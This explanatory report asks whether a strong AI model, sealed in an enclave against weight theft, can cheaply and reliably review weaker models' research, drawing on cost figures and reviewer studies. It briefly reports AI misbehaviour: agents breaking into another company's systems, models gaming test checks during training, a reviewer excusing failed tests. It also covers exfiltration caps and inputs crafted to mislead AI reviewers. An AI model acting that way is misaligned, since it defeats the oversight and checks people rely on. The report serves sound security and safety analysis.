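# Strong AI models as reviewers of weaker models' research: is checking cheap and reliable enough?

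## Why use the strongest model to review research instead of doing it?

An AI developer that fears the theft of its most capable model can run only a few copies of it and use them only to check weaker models' research. The weaker models write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results. The strong model reads their work and either accepts it or sends it back. This makes the strong model less exposed to theft, but the developer gives up some of what it could do. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much a check costs and how many errors it catches.

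### What a thief takes

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and a large model has many billions of them. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. In May 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described weights as critical numerical parameters and said that anyone who obtained them could use its models without the protections it adds in deployment.

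Losing a model's weights to theft is permanent because the thief has a copy that the developer cannot take back. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in chip memory, describes them as months of engineering and millions of dollars of computing in a compact, executable form. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, considered the lost intellectual property the smaller part of the damage. Thieves can also strip out the safety training, and the developer loses control over who uses the model and for what.

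Unauthorised access to a model is a milder problem than a copy running on someone else's machines, because the company can close an account but can't shut off the copy. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a group of outsiders reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through a contractor's access.

The standard reference on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It defines five security levels, the highest of which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The report covers 38 distinct routes of attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The law firm Hogan Lovells says one group of these routes includes extra copies of the weights that nobody monitors properly.

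### Why heavy internal use adds risk

A chip needs access to a model's weights to run it, so someone might steal the weights from any machine that runs the model. *CloakLM* therefore treats inference, the running of models, as a high-risk phase. Inference is spread across rented chips, shared data centres and distant sites, and it uses files that stay the same over millions of requests.

Research inside the company now contributes heavily to that load. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, published by Bloomberg, reports that more than 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the figure as about 30,000 on the company's most-used internal platform. An agent is a session in which a model works through a task with tools such as a code editor.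 One copy of the model's weights, loaded across a group of chips, can serve many agents at once, so there are far fewer copies than agents, but the number of copies grows with the amount of work.

Keeping fewer copies of the model lowers the risk of theft but doesn't remove it, because a thief needs only one copy. As a rough example, suppose each copy has a 1% chance per year of being stolen, independently of the others. With *n* copies, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% for 100 copies, just under 10% for ten and 1% for one.

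Assuming that the copies are at independent risk overstates the benefit of running fewer of them. Ten copies in one building share the same guards, administrators and software, so a single break-in may reach them all. Going from ten copies to two in the same room therefore achieves little, but a cut that lets the developer close nine sites out of ten achieves a lot. The developer also needs to protect the stored file from which it loads each copy, however few copies are running.

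### The enclave arrangement

In the reviewing arrangement, the strongest model runs in an enclave, a sealed and closely guarded computing environment. The weaker models work outside it on ordinary research machines, where they write code, run experiments and draft reports. When work is ready for review, it goes into the enclave, where the strong model reads it and returns a verdict with comments that the weaker model can act on.

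*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft published in March, already proposes in detail how to seal off a model. It sets out what RAND's fifth security level would require against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Every system that needs direct access to the weights would sit in a "Weight Enclave", within a single facility and on a network with no outside connection. Hardware would limit how fast data can leave, so that stealing the weights would take too long even if every other defence failed. The draft is mainly about developers close to automating their own research, for whom the model's internal work matters more than sales. A developer that also serves the same model to the public from many data centres would gain much less from sealing off its research copies.

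A cap on outgoing data works only if the weights are much larger than the traffic that has to pass, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. Reviewing fits that requirement well. Suppose a strong model's weights fill one terabyte. If the model powered 30,000 agents that each wrote 50 tokens a second without pause (a token is a short piece of text, about four characters of English), they would send out roughly half a terabyte a day. A cap that allowed this much traffic would also let a thief send out the full weights in about two days. Real agents would send less, because they spend much of their time waiting. If the model instead reviewed 10,000 submissions a day and wrote 500 tokens on each, it would send out 20 megabytes a day, and at that rate a terabyte would take more than a century. The margin has to be wide because thieves could shrink the weights far more than developers usually assume,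 as Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.

The reviewer can still think at length, though its private reasoning may be many times longer than its verdict. To save outgoing capacity, Thiergart and colleagues suggest, among other measures, stripping such reasoning from a model's answers before they leave. Reviewing also makes it somewhat harder for a thief to hide stolen weights in the model's output. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists the size of the weights and the predictability of a model's output as the defender's two advantages. The attacker's main advantage is that users normally expect to make an enormous number of calls to a model each day. A model that only reviews receives fewer calls, and its answers have a regular form.

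The enclave also restricts the reviewer, because Thiergart and colleagues allow only tested and signed software inside and forbid interactive coding there. A reviewer could therefore read a submitted program but not run it in the enclave; any rerun would have to happen outside, with the results passed in. The draft also warns of outside material written to mislead AI code reviewers, and describes detecting it reliably as an unsolved problem. A weaker model that picked up such material while working could pass it on to the reviewer in its submission.

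### Who has proposed what

No single author proposed the whole arrangement. Brown and colleagues credit Greenblatt with a 2024 proposal to limit a server's uploads to the minimum needed to meet customer demand. Anthropic had preliminary limits of this kind in place by May 2025. Thiergart and colleagues come closest to the full division of labour. They suggest that one way to save outgoing capacity is for the strong model to send out high-level experiment plans for "less capable models" to carry out, but their draft does not go on to have the strong model check the results.

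Developers have begun to restrict internal use of their strongest models, partly for reasons other than theft. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. OpenAI then paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet, and gradually restored it under new controls. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" as a result. For Astra, its next model, OpenAI strengthened the protection and encryption of weights and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named the dangers as misuse and unauthorised actions by the model, not theft. The episode is still relevant to theft because it shows how much research a developer loses when it confines its best model and has no other way to do the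 work.

Anthropic has tried to measure that loss directly. *Previous goals*, an archive of its security plans, describes a small mock research environment with isolated networks and a few limited remote connections, meant in part to show how isolation affects productivity. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it had built a prototype and planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". It had put most of its effort into running workloads to see how much isolation would reduce productivity, and had left the physical security for later.

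Even a perfect enclave would protect only the strong model. The weaker models' experiments, and whatever they discover about how to build better AI, stay on the ordinary research network and need their own defences. RAND judged in a later report that such algorithmic insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread over many people and systems.

### Measuring a reviewer

This report uses a few terms to compare experiments run by different groups. The worker is the weaker, cheaper model that produces the code, experiment or analysis. The reviewer is the stronger model that reads the worker's output, judges it against a specification of what the work should do or show, and accepts it or sends it back. The reviewer may see only a written report, or also the artifacts behind it (the code, logs, data and result files). The review budget is the number of tokens or amount of money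 the reviewer may use on one piece of work.

Suppose that workers hand in 100 submissions, 40 of them defective, and that the reviewer decides as follows.

| | Sent back | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Correct | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

Recall is the share of defective work that the reviewer flags, in this case 30 out of 40, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct work that it flags, 6 out of 60, or 10%. An escaped error is a defect in work that the reviewer accepted. If each defective submission contains one defect, ten errors escaped, and about 16% of the accepted work (10 of 64) is wrong. Without the review, 40% would have been wrong.

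If the workers were better and only 4 submissions were defective instead of 40, the same reviewer would catch 3 of them and also send back about 10 of the 96 correct ones. Most of its objections would then be mistaken, and workers would spend time repairing sound work. Recall means little without the false alarm rate, since a reviewer that rejects everything has a recall of 100%.

To calculate recall, an experimenter has to know which submissions are defective. Nobody has a complete list for real research, so many experiments use errors planted on purpose. Most errors in the published evidence, planted or natural, are the kind an honest worker makes, such as a bug or a missing control. A worker trying to deceive the reviewer would choose errors that are hard to see, so recall measured on honest mistakes would probably overstate how often the reviewer caught that worker's errors.

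### Four meanings of "cheaper"

Checking research can take fewer tokens than doing it. A worker may use millions of tokens on false starts and failed runs before it submits a report that the reviewer can read in some tens of thousands. But checking may not be cheaper, because a token from the strong model usually costs more than one from a weak model, so a careful review of a small task can cost more than the task itself.

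An experiment that needs two days of computing takes just as long whichever model starts it, and a review then adds to the wait before anyone can build on the result.

For theft, the number of copies of the strong model running at once matters more than the other three quantities, and it can change independently of them. Ten copies working for one hour do as much reviewing as one copy working for ten hours, with the same number of tokens and about the same bill, but ten copies are exposed to theft instead of one. A lower price per token saves money without changing the number of copies. Published studies mostly report tokens or money, and converting their figures into copies also requires knowing how many workers one reviewer can serve.

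The arrangement can succeed only if reviewing is both quick and reliable. A review must take much less of the strong model's working time than the research itself would, or the developer will need nearly as many copies of the model as before. The reviewer must also catch the errors that would change a conclusion or break a system, without rejecting so much sound work that research stalls. These requirements are in tension because the obvious way to catch more errors is to let the reviewer read more and think longer, which reduces the time saved.

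## Is checking a piece of research cheaper than producing it?

Checking a sizeable experiment is usually cheaper than producing it, as long as the reviewer reads the worker's output and does not repeat the work. The saving shrinks as the review becomes more thorough, and it can disappear for a small change to a program.

### Why finding an answer takes longer than refuting one

Producing a result usually involves working through failed attempts, while refuting it takes only one counterexample, such as an input that crashes the program or a test question that also appears in the training data.

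The gap between the work of finding an answer and the work of checking it is widest in number puzzles. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second by multiplying them. Sudoku is a milder case, where the solver may try hundreds of placements but the checker needs only one pass to confirm that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9. In both puzzles the answer is its own certificate, a short piece of evidence that settles whether the answer is right.

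In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei compares how long tasks take to check with how long they take to do. A sudoku is much quicker to check than to solve. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and Wei says the same of some data-processing programs, because following another person's code can take as long as writing it afresh. Other tasks take longer to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

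Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes a few seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely matches the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. He was explaining which tasks AI developers can most easily train models to do, so his conditions are stricter than a reviewer of research needs. A 20-minute review is far too slow for his purpose, but it still saves a lot of time if the work took a day. Research most often fails the condition that checks closely match quality, because a report can look excellent and be wrong.

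Preparation can make checking less work. Anyone with an answer key can mark a competition problem immediately, and a computer with a thorough set of tests can judge a program without reading it. Wei calls this preparation front-loading. It suits a developer with many workers, since the strong model could write one set of tests and use it on hundreds of submissions. It saves less work in research, where each experiment tends to need its own tests.

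### The dispute between Christiano and Wentworth

Two researchers in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, have argued for years over how often checking is easier than producing, as it is with puzzles. One of them, Paul Christiano, holds that checking is much easier in nearly every field of research and development. In his view, recognising a good machine-learning paper is easier than writing one, although the reader may also need the code or an independent replication, and testing whether a new chip works is far easier than designing and manufacturing it.

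John Wentworth objected in 2022 that the intuition that checking is easier than producing comes from a biased sample, because people who consider the question tend to think of problems in the class NP, which are roughly those whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it stops.

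Christiano replied that a reviewer doesn't have to decide every case. If a worker submits a program that the reviewer can't follow, the reviewer can send it back and ask for a clearer one. This approach suits the enclave arrangement because the strong model has the power to refuse work. But rejecting work that the reviewer can't follow raises the false alarm rate, since some of it will be correct.

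They also disagreed about how much a reviewer has to catch. Wentworth argued that reviewing papers seems easy only because nobody expects reviewers to find every problem. Christiano thought that a meaningful chance of catching each problem was enough to make delegation useful, and that confirming a flaw is easy once someone has pointed it out. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, likewise says in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that deciding whether a reported bug in code is real takes much less effort than finding it. That helps whoever receives the review, but the strong model still has to find the bug.

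Wentworth later traced most of his differences with Christiano about AI to this question. He wrote in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that if he came to believe checking is generally easy, he would also conclude that delegation is viable in some deep and general sense. But checking can be easier than producing and still be hard. A review might take a tenth of the effort of an experiment and still miss half of the experiment's serious errors. Christiano's everyday examples are good evidence that checking takes less effort than producing, but much weaker evidence that it catches enough errors.

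### Why accepting work costs more than rejecting it

A reviewer can reject an experiment after finding one serious error, but has to rule out every serious error before accepting it. Suppose a serious error could be in any of 20 places, such as the scoring code or the choice of baseline, and each place takes equal effort to check. If the work contains one error in a random place, a reviewer who stops on finding it needs 10.5 checks on average. If the work is sound, the reviewer needs all 20. If 60 of every 100 submissions are sound and the rest contain one error each, the average is 16.2 checks. If 96 are sound, it is 19.6. Each review therefore takes slightly more work when the workers are better, although fewer submissions need repeat reviews.

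The calculation assumes that the reviewer knows all 20 places, but research rarely comes with anything that guarantees such a list is complete. If a report claims that one training method beats another by two percentage points, its table would look the same whether the method was better or the test questions had leaked into the training data. Careful readers can miss errors even in a mathematical proof, where the whole argument is on the page. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

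The specification may be incomplete too. A worker can follow the instructions exactly and still not answer the question the researcher had in mind. To catch this, the reviewer has to work out what the researcher wanted, and reading the submission more closely won't help much. Writing a specification precise enough to remove this doubt can take as much effort as the work itself, which is one reason few programmers formally prove their code correct.

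### Is the advantage reversing for coding agents?

*The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), argues that models can now write complicated programs with little difficulty, and that checking those programs reliably has become harder than writing them. Any test or reviewing model only approximates what the user wanted, and users often can't say what they wanted until they see a program that gets it wrong. Training makes the mismatch worse, because a model rewarded for passing a check learns to exploit the check's weaknesses.

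Their bug-fixing tasks show how incomplete a specification can be. The team built the tasks from real changes to public code and had a model judge whether each task's instructions and tests made sense. Some instructions referred to private chat discussions that no worker could see. Some tests checked a function unrelated to the request or required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake. The judge's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was above 90 out of 100 for identifying whether instructions were clear. Its best score for identifying whether the tests matched the instructions was 81, which it reached only when the team also gave it the correct fix.

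The team also measured cheating during training. When they rewarded a model only for passing tests, 28.57% of its attempts on three benchmarks passed using a suspicious shortcut, such as looking up the original fix. After they trained it with a monitor that penalised shortcuts, that share fell to 0.56%, and passes without a detected shortcut rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The same kind of monitor also measured the cheating, so the 0.56% excludes any shortcut the monitor couldn't recognise.

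Their most relevant experiment for research tested reviewers on whole programs. Models wrote up to four versions of each of 104 programs from written descriptions. A reviewing agent scored each version, and the team compared these scores with results from the original projects' tests. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the version with the highest test score 70.4% of the time. But the programs it rated 8 or higher, the team's passing threshold, had an average test score of only 0.615 out of 1. Some of the shortfall may reflect tests that relied on details missing from the descriptions, but a reviewer that approved work of this standard would miss many errors.

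The team found several causes by studying a weaker reviewer, Qwen-Plus. It often read the code without running anything and passed programs that looked right. It tested individual functions in programs that failed as a whole. Occasionally it repaired the worker's code before scoring it, or excused a failed test. It also read too much of the code. Telling it to read only the relevant parts raised its success rate at picking the best version from 62.4% to 67.4%, so reading less can sometimes make a review both cheaper and more accurate. A longer list of rules then lowered the rate to 59.6%.

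These results are good evidence that reliable checking is hard, but they don't show that it costs more than producing the research, because the team never compared how many tokens reviewers and workers used. Cost was part of the reason they decided against a reviewer that would click freely around web pages, which would have needed many rounds of model calls. They had a model plan all the clicks at once instead. The argument about training also applies only partly to the enclave arrangement, because a worker that never trains on the reviewer's verdicts isn't under the same pressure to exploit them. However, a developer might be tempted to use thousands of expert verdicts as training data.

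One of the team's experiments compared checking work with producing more of it. They fine-tuned a model on about 9,100 programming sessions that a reviewer had approved, and it scored 23.5 on a programming benchmark, against 21.6 for a model trained on the same number of sessions chosen at random. Training on all 19,050 sessions, without the reviewer's filter, raised the score to 24.8 but used more compute. More unchecked work can replace checking in training data, where a few bad examples do little harm, but not in an experiment whose result decides what a laboratory builds next.

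### Why reading costs a language model less than writing

A language model writes one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chips have to load the model's weights from memory again, which takes much of the time. When the model reads a document, all the tokens are already available, so the chips can process thousands of them in one pass through the weights. Reading a long file therefore takes much less chip time than writing one of the same length.

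Anthropic charges less for the text a model reads than for the text it writes. Its rate card lists Claude Mythos 5.1, a strong model with limited availability, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If the developer stores the processed text in a cache, Mythos 5.1 can reread it for $0.25 per million tokens. The same rereading costs $0.20 with the newer Mythos 5.2. Anthropic sets the price of rereading at 2.5% of the input price, so input for Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens.

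A reviewer reads much more than it writes, so it benefits from these prices. Thinking reduces the benefit, because Anthropic bills it as output and the default allowance can run to tens of thousands of tokens per request. If a reviewer reads 100,000 tokens and thinks for 20,000, the thinking costs as much as the reading.

The illustrative table below uses the list prices for Mythos 5.1 and invented token counts for a medium-sized experiment. An agent resends its whole history with each call, so the row for cached text assumes 400 calls with an average history of 100,000 tokens. The table leaves out the small surcharge for storing text in the cache.

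| | Price per million tokens | Strong model does the experiment | Strong model reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text read for the first time | $10.00 | 1,000,000 tokens: $10.00 | 150,000 tokens: $1.50 |
| Text reread from the cache | $0.25 | 40,000,000 tokens: $10.00 | none |
| Text written, including thinking | $50.00 | 400,000 tokens: $20.00 | 20,000 tokens: $1.00 |
| Total | | $40.00 | $2.50 |

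The review costs a sixteenth as much as the experiment, but a cheaper model still has to do the experiment. Claude Sonnet 5.5's cache price implies an input price of $2. If its output costs five times as much as its input, as with Mythos 5.1, the same work would cost $10. Delegating the experiment and reviewing it once would then cost $12.50 instead of $40.

The saving in the strong model's time is similar, and for an enclave it matters more than the saving in cost. At 50 tokens a second, the strong model would spend more than two hours writing to do the experiment and less than seven minutes to review it.

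Reviewing a small task can cost more than doing it. Suppose a worker fixes a bug in 20 calls, with an average history of 30,000 tokens, reading 100,000 new tokens and writing 20,000. The strong model could do this itself for $2.15. If the reviewer needs to read 150,000 tokens of surrounding code to judge the fix, the review alone costs $2.50. Workers can reduce this cost by submitting related changes together, so that the reviewer reads the surrounding code once.

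Caching also makes a second review cheap. Rereading the 150,000 tokens costs less than four cents, so checking for a different kind of error costs little more than the dollar for the review's output. The review has to follow quickly, though, because the cache lasts five minutes by default for customers who pay by the token.

### OpenAI's test of its code reviewer

OpenAI has directly tested whether code is cheaper to check than to write, using Codex, a coding agent it trained to do both. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the reviewer performed on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code.

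Trębacz and colleagues began with bugs that an earlier reviewer had found in OpenAI's own code and that people had confirmed. They then had a newer reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, examine the same changes under a range of review budgets, and counted how many of the known bugs it found again. It found a large share of the severe bugs using only a small fraction of the tokens that the generator had used. Larger budgets mostly improved its calibration (how well its confidence matched the facts) and reduced its false alarms. The paper describes the share of bugs and the fraction of tokens in words and charts but doesn't state percentages, so it is better evidence that checking uses fewer tokens than of how many fewer it uses.

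The reviewer did consistently better on human-written code than on code written by Codex, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster as the budget shrank. A laboratory whose workers are all models should expect results like those on Codex's code. The reviewer may have done worse on that code because a model tends to overlook the same things when it reviews as when it writes. If so, a different reviewer might do better.

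OpenAI also tracked the reviewer in everyday use, where it commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. If the reviewer had left only one comment on each Codex-written request it commented on, review would have changed about one in six Codex-written requests. These rates measure whether people found the comments worth acting on, but recall is unknown because nobody counted the bugs that the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues saw fewer accepted changes that later needed a bug fix, which suggests that the reviews caught some errors that would otherwise have got through.

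The budget experiment's test set contained only bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found, and these are probably easier for a similar reviewer to find than bugs nobody has noticed. Recall on all serious bugs could therefore be much lower than recall on the known ones. The researchers also couldn't tell from this test set whether the reviewer was right when a larger budget led it to raise something new.

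The second limit is that the generator and the reviewer were the same underlying model. This makes the token comparison more useful to a developer with an enclave, who wants to know how many of that same model's tokens are saved. But it doesn't show how well a strong model would review a weaker one. Using the same model for both also creates a risk that it learns to write code that gets past its own review. Trębacz and colleagues checked for this by comparing results on model-written and human-written changes. They saw no clear sign of it, but had no direct way to measure it.

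OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall to avoid annoying programmers with false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues wanted each comment to have a high expected value:

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a reviewer's comment has a 30% chance of being right and takes an hour to check, and a false alarm wastes another hour. If the bug would waste 20 hours of later work, the comment saves an average of 0.3 × 20 − 1 − 0.7 × 1, or 4.3 hours. If the bug would waste only half an hour, the comment wastes about an hour and a half on average. When many later experiments depend on the research, a reviewer should therefore raise more doubtful points than OpenAI's product does, and its developer should plan for the time workers will spend on them.

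Checking a difficult comment can realistically take an hour. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk with the same title as the written study, Trębacz recalled several comments on her own code that she first thought were wrong. She found that Codex had been right only after an hour of close work. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to judge the comments also found it hard when the code wasn't their own. Confirming a reported bug is usually easier than finding it, as Leike argued, but it can still take a lot of work.

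### What developers charge for a review

Anthropic sells a more expensive kind of review. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, its March 2026 announcement, gives an average price of $15 to $25 per pull request and an average time of about 20 minutes. Anthropic says that several agents examine the change in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem, and that a further step checks the suspected problems against how the code behaves. It also says that the price rises with the size of the change, the complexity of the code and the number of suspected problems to check.

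Writing the code may cost less than reviewing it. According to Anthropic's cost guide, the average developer at companies using its coding agent, Claude Code, spends about $13 per active day, and 90% spend less than $30. If a developer opens one pull request a day, reviewing it costs 1.2 to 1.9 times as much as the AI's share of writing it. If the developer opens one every five working days, the review costs 23% to 38% as much. The comparison is rough because the averages may come from different customers and models, and developers also write some code themselves.

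The cost of a review depends heavily on its design. The single reading in the illustration cost $2.50, while Anthropic's reviews cost $15 to $25, six to ten times as much. At that price, having the strong model review the $40 experiment would save between 38% and 63% of the cost of having it do the work itself, compared with 94% for the single reading. The thorough review is worth the extra money only if it catches enough additional errors, and neither company has published a comparison of the two kinds of review on the same code.

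Anthropic's own results are favourable but limited. The share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the system. The reviewer found issues in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes shorter than 50 lines. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. That figure probably understates the errors, because engineers may ignore a mistaken comment without marking it. Like OpenAI's figures, these come from the company that sells the reviewer, and the share of real problems it finds is unknown.

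### Checks that require running the experiment again

Some errors don't show up in the text. The Qwen Team's reviewer passed faulty programs when it read them without running them, and a reviewer can likewise pass an experiment whose code looks correct but doesn't produce the reported numbers. Rerunning the experiment has to happen outside the enclave. It takes hardly any of the strong model's time, but it uses computing power and delays the verdict.

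Rerunning a program with a quick set of tests may cost a few cents, but repeating a model's training can cost far more. Suppose an experiment used eight chips for two days, or 384 chip-hours, and each chip rents for $3 an hour. Repeating it would take two days and cost $1,152, several hundred times as much as the $2.50 review.

Repeating an experiment once may not be enough to check a result either, because chance in training makes two runs of the same program give slightly different results. Suppose a worker reports that a new method beats an old one by one percentage point, and that results vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. With *n* runs of each method, the standard error of the difference is √(2/*n*) points. With one run of each, that is 1.4 points, which is larger than the claimed improvement. To reduce it to half a point, the developer needs eight runs of each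 method. Those 16 runs cost about $18,000, so checking the result costs as much as conducting the experiment properly would have.

Rerunning is more worthwhile when the worker has tried many versions and reported the best. Suppose the worker tried 30 equally good versions whose scores had the same random variation. The best would score about two points above the average purely by luck. If the developer reruns only that version, its expected score falls back to the average, and the apparent gain will usually shrink or vanish. This check uses a thirtieth of the computing power that the search did, but the reviewer will know to ask for it only if the worker reports how many versions it tried.

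A developer can also ask for less than a full rerun. Recalculating the tables from saved result files takes minutes and catches mistakes in the analysis, but not in the training. A short run on a fraction of the data can show whether the code works as described, but some effects appear only at full size. Rerunning a random tenth of the experiments cuts the cost by 90%, but misses nine out of ten of the errors that only a full rerun would reveal. The strong model could improve on random selection by choosing results that look surprising or that much later work depends on.

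## Are a weaker model's mistakes easier for a stronger model to find?

Weaker models usually make mistakes that are easier to catch, because they contradict themselves and get simple steps wrong. But they also make more mistakes, and a reviewer tends to miss errors it would have made itself. If a developer trains the weaker model on the stronger model's output, or builds the two models similarly, the stronger model's reviews may be worse than the difference in ability suggests.

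### How recall depends on the worker

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer problems and check one another's answers. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion weights, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The problems all had known answers, and included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 testing college-level knowledge and 901 testing reasoning in ordinary language. Each model attempted each problem 64 times. The reviewing models then judged eight of those 64 attempts, half of them wrong where possible, without seeing the correct answer.

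The researchers measured recall, the share of wrong answers that a reviewer rejects, which they call the "true negative rate". It fell steeply as the workers improved. When reviewing mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the errors made by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those made by Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, they used only problems that every worker had got wrong at least once. The pattern held in all three subjects and for nearly all reviewers, including a larger model with 235 billion weights and two that reason at length before giving a verdict. False alarms became only slightly rarer with stronger workers.

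The 17% figure doesn't apply to the enclave arrangement, because the reviewer, Qwen2.5-72B, was weaker at math than Qwen3-32B, the model it reviewed. On one set of hard problems, Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40% and Qwen3-32B about 60%. The 68% figure is a better guide to how well a strong model reviews a much weaker one, though even then the reviewer missed about a third of the errors.

### Why coherent mistakes escape

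One of the study's problems shows why a strong worker's errors are harder to see. Two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the task is to find the probability that their sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the probability is 1/36 + 25/36, or 13/18.

Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then counted an odd sum as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, calculated the correct answer, 13/18, and rejected Llama's. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2 and answered 25/36, but its later steps followed correctly from that mistake. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this answer, although it had solved the same problem correctly when reviewing Llama's.

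Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation on a larger scale by having another model search 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, elementary mathematical errors and missing conclusions. These visible faults became less common as the models that wrote the answers improved.

Research reports can contain both kinds of error. If a worker gives the number of test questions as 500 in one table and 480 in another, a careful reader can find the contradiction without knowing anything about the experiment. If the worker accidentally gives the new method more training time than the old one, the numbers in the report may still all agree. A stronger worker would probably make fewer errors of the first kind, so a larger share of its errors would be of the second.

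### Why reviewers reject correct work

Problem difficulty mainly affected false alarms. Reviewers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject correct work when their own solution is wrong. In another of the study's problems, Alice and Bob have identical bags of five differently coloured balls. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags match again if Bob returns either of the two balls that share a colour. He picks from six balls, so the probability is 1/3. A small model got this right, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the small model's answer. Of GPT-4o's false alarms on hard problems, 39.1% contained a mistake in its own solution.

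This habit can make a reviewer less accurate than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three possible answers and the reviewer always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer and accepts about half of the wrong ones, because a worker that is also wrong has only two answers to pick from. Zhou and colleagues saw accuracy fall below chance in this way on hard reasoning questions.

The researchers combine both kinds of mistake in one score, balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of correct answers that the reviewer accepts. Guessing gives 50%. On hard mathematics problems, which the 15 models solved 10% to 30% of the time on average, balanced accuracy rose at first with the reviewer's own problem-solving ability and then levelled off near 65%. A reviewer at that level might, for example, catch half of the errors and reject a fifth of the correct answers.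 On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy kept rising with the reviewer's problem-solving ability.

The plateau probably reflects the limits of these models, since even the best of them failed on many of the hard problems. A much stronger reviewer would find some of those problems easy. But an AI developer's research includes questions that its best model can't answer reliably either, and the same plateau could appear on those. Reviewers of experiments also face a version of the false-alarm problem. They can't work out an experiment's result in advance the way they can work out a sum, so a reviewer that relies on its expectations may reject a result because it is surprising.

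### How weak should the workers be?

Review can close most of the accuracy gap between a weaker and a stronger model. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B answered correctly 10.3 percentage points more often than Gemma2-9B. Among the answers GPT-4o accepted on review, the gap was only 2.5 points. Across all the problems in a subject, review more often closed 30% to 50% of the gap.

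A wide gap in ability therefore raises recall, but it also means the work under review is worse. The table below combines the two recall figures from Zhou and colleagues with invented defect rates and a false alarm rate of 10% for both workers.

| Out of 100 submissions | Weak worker | Strong worker |
|---|---|---|
| Defective | 50 | 20 |
| Recall | 68% | 17% |
| Escaped errors | 16 | 17 |
| Correct work accepted | 45 | 72 |
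| Share of accepted work that is wrong | 26% | 19% |
| Reviews per correct piece accepted | 2.2 | 1.4 |

The number of errors that escape differs by at most one between the two workers, but the weak worker delivers much less correct work and takes about 60% more of the strong model's reviewing time per correct result. If only 25 of the weak worker's submissions were defective, though, 8 errors would escape and 11% of its accepted work would be wrong, compared with 19% for the strong worker. A developer therefore can't choose between workers by recall alone, and would also have to measure how often each one fails on the kind of research the developer does.

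The mathematics results also make weak workers look better than they would in research, because each worker made 64 attempts and the reviewer could discard the bad ones. Repeated attempts are harder to make in research, where another try at an experiment may take two days, than in mathematics, where another try uses a few hundred tokens.

One comparison in the study measures how many tokens the strong model saves by reviewing answers instead of writing them. GPT-4o solved 95.2% of the 181 problems on its own, writing an average of 482 tokens for each. When the small model Qwen3-4B wrote the answers and GPT-4o only reviewed them, 95.4% of the accepted answers were correct and GPT-4o used 193 tokens on each, 60% fewer. However, Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time without review, so the saving came on a task where there were few mistakes to find.

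### Newer models and harder proofs

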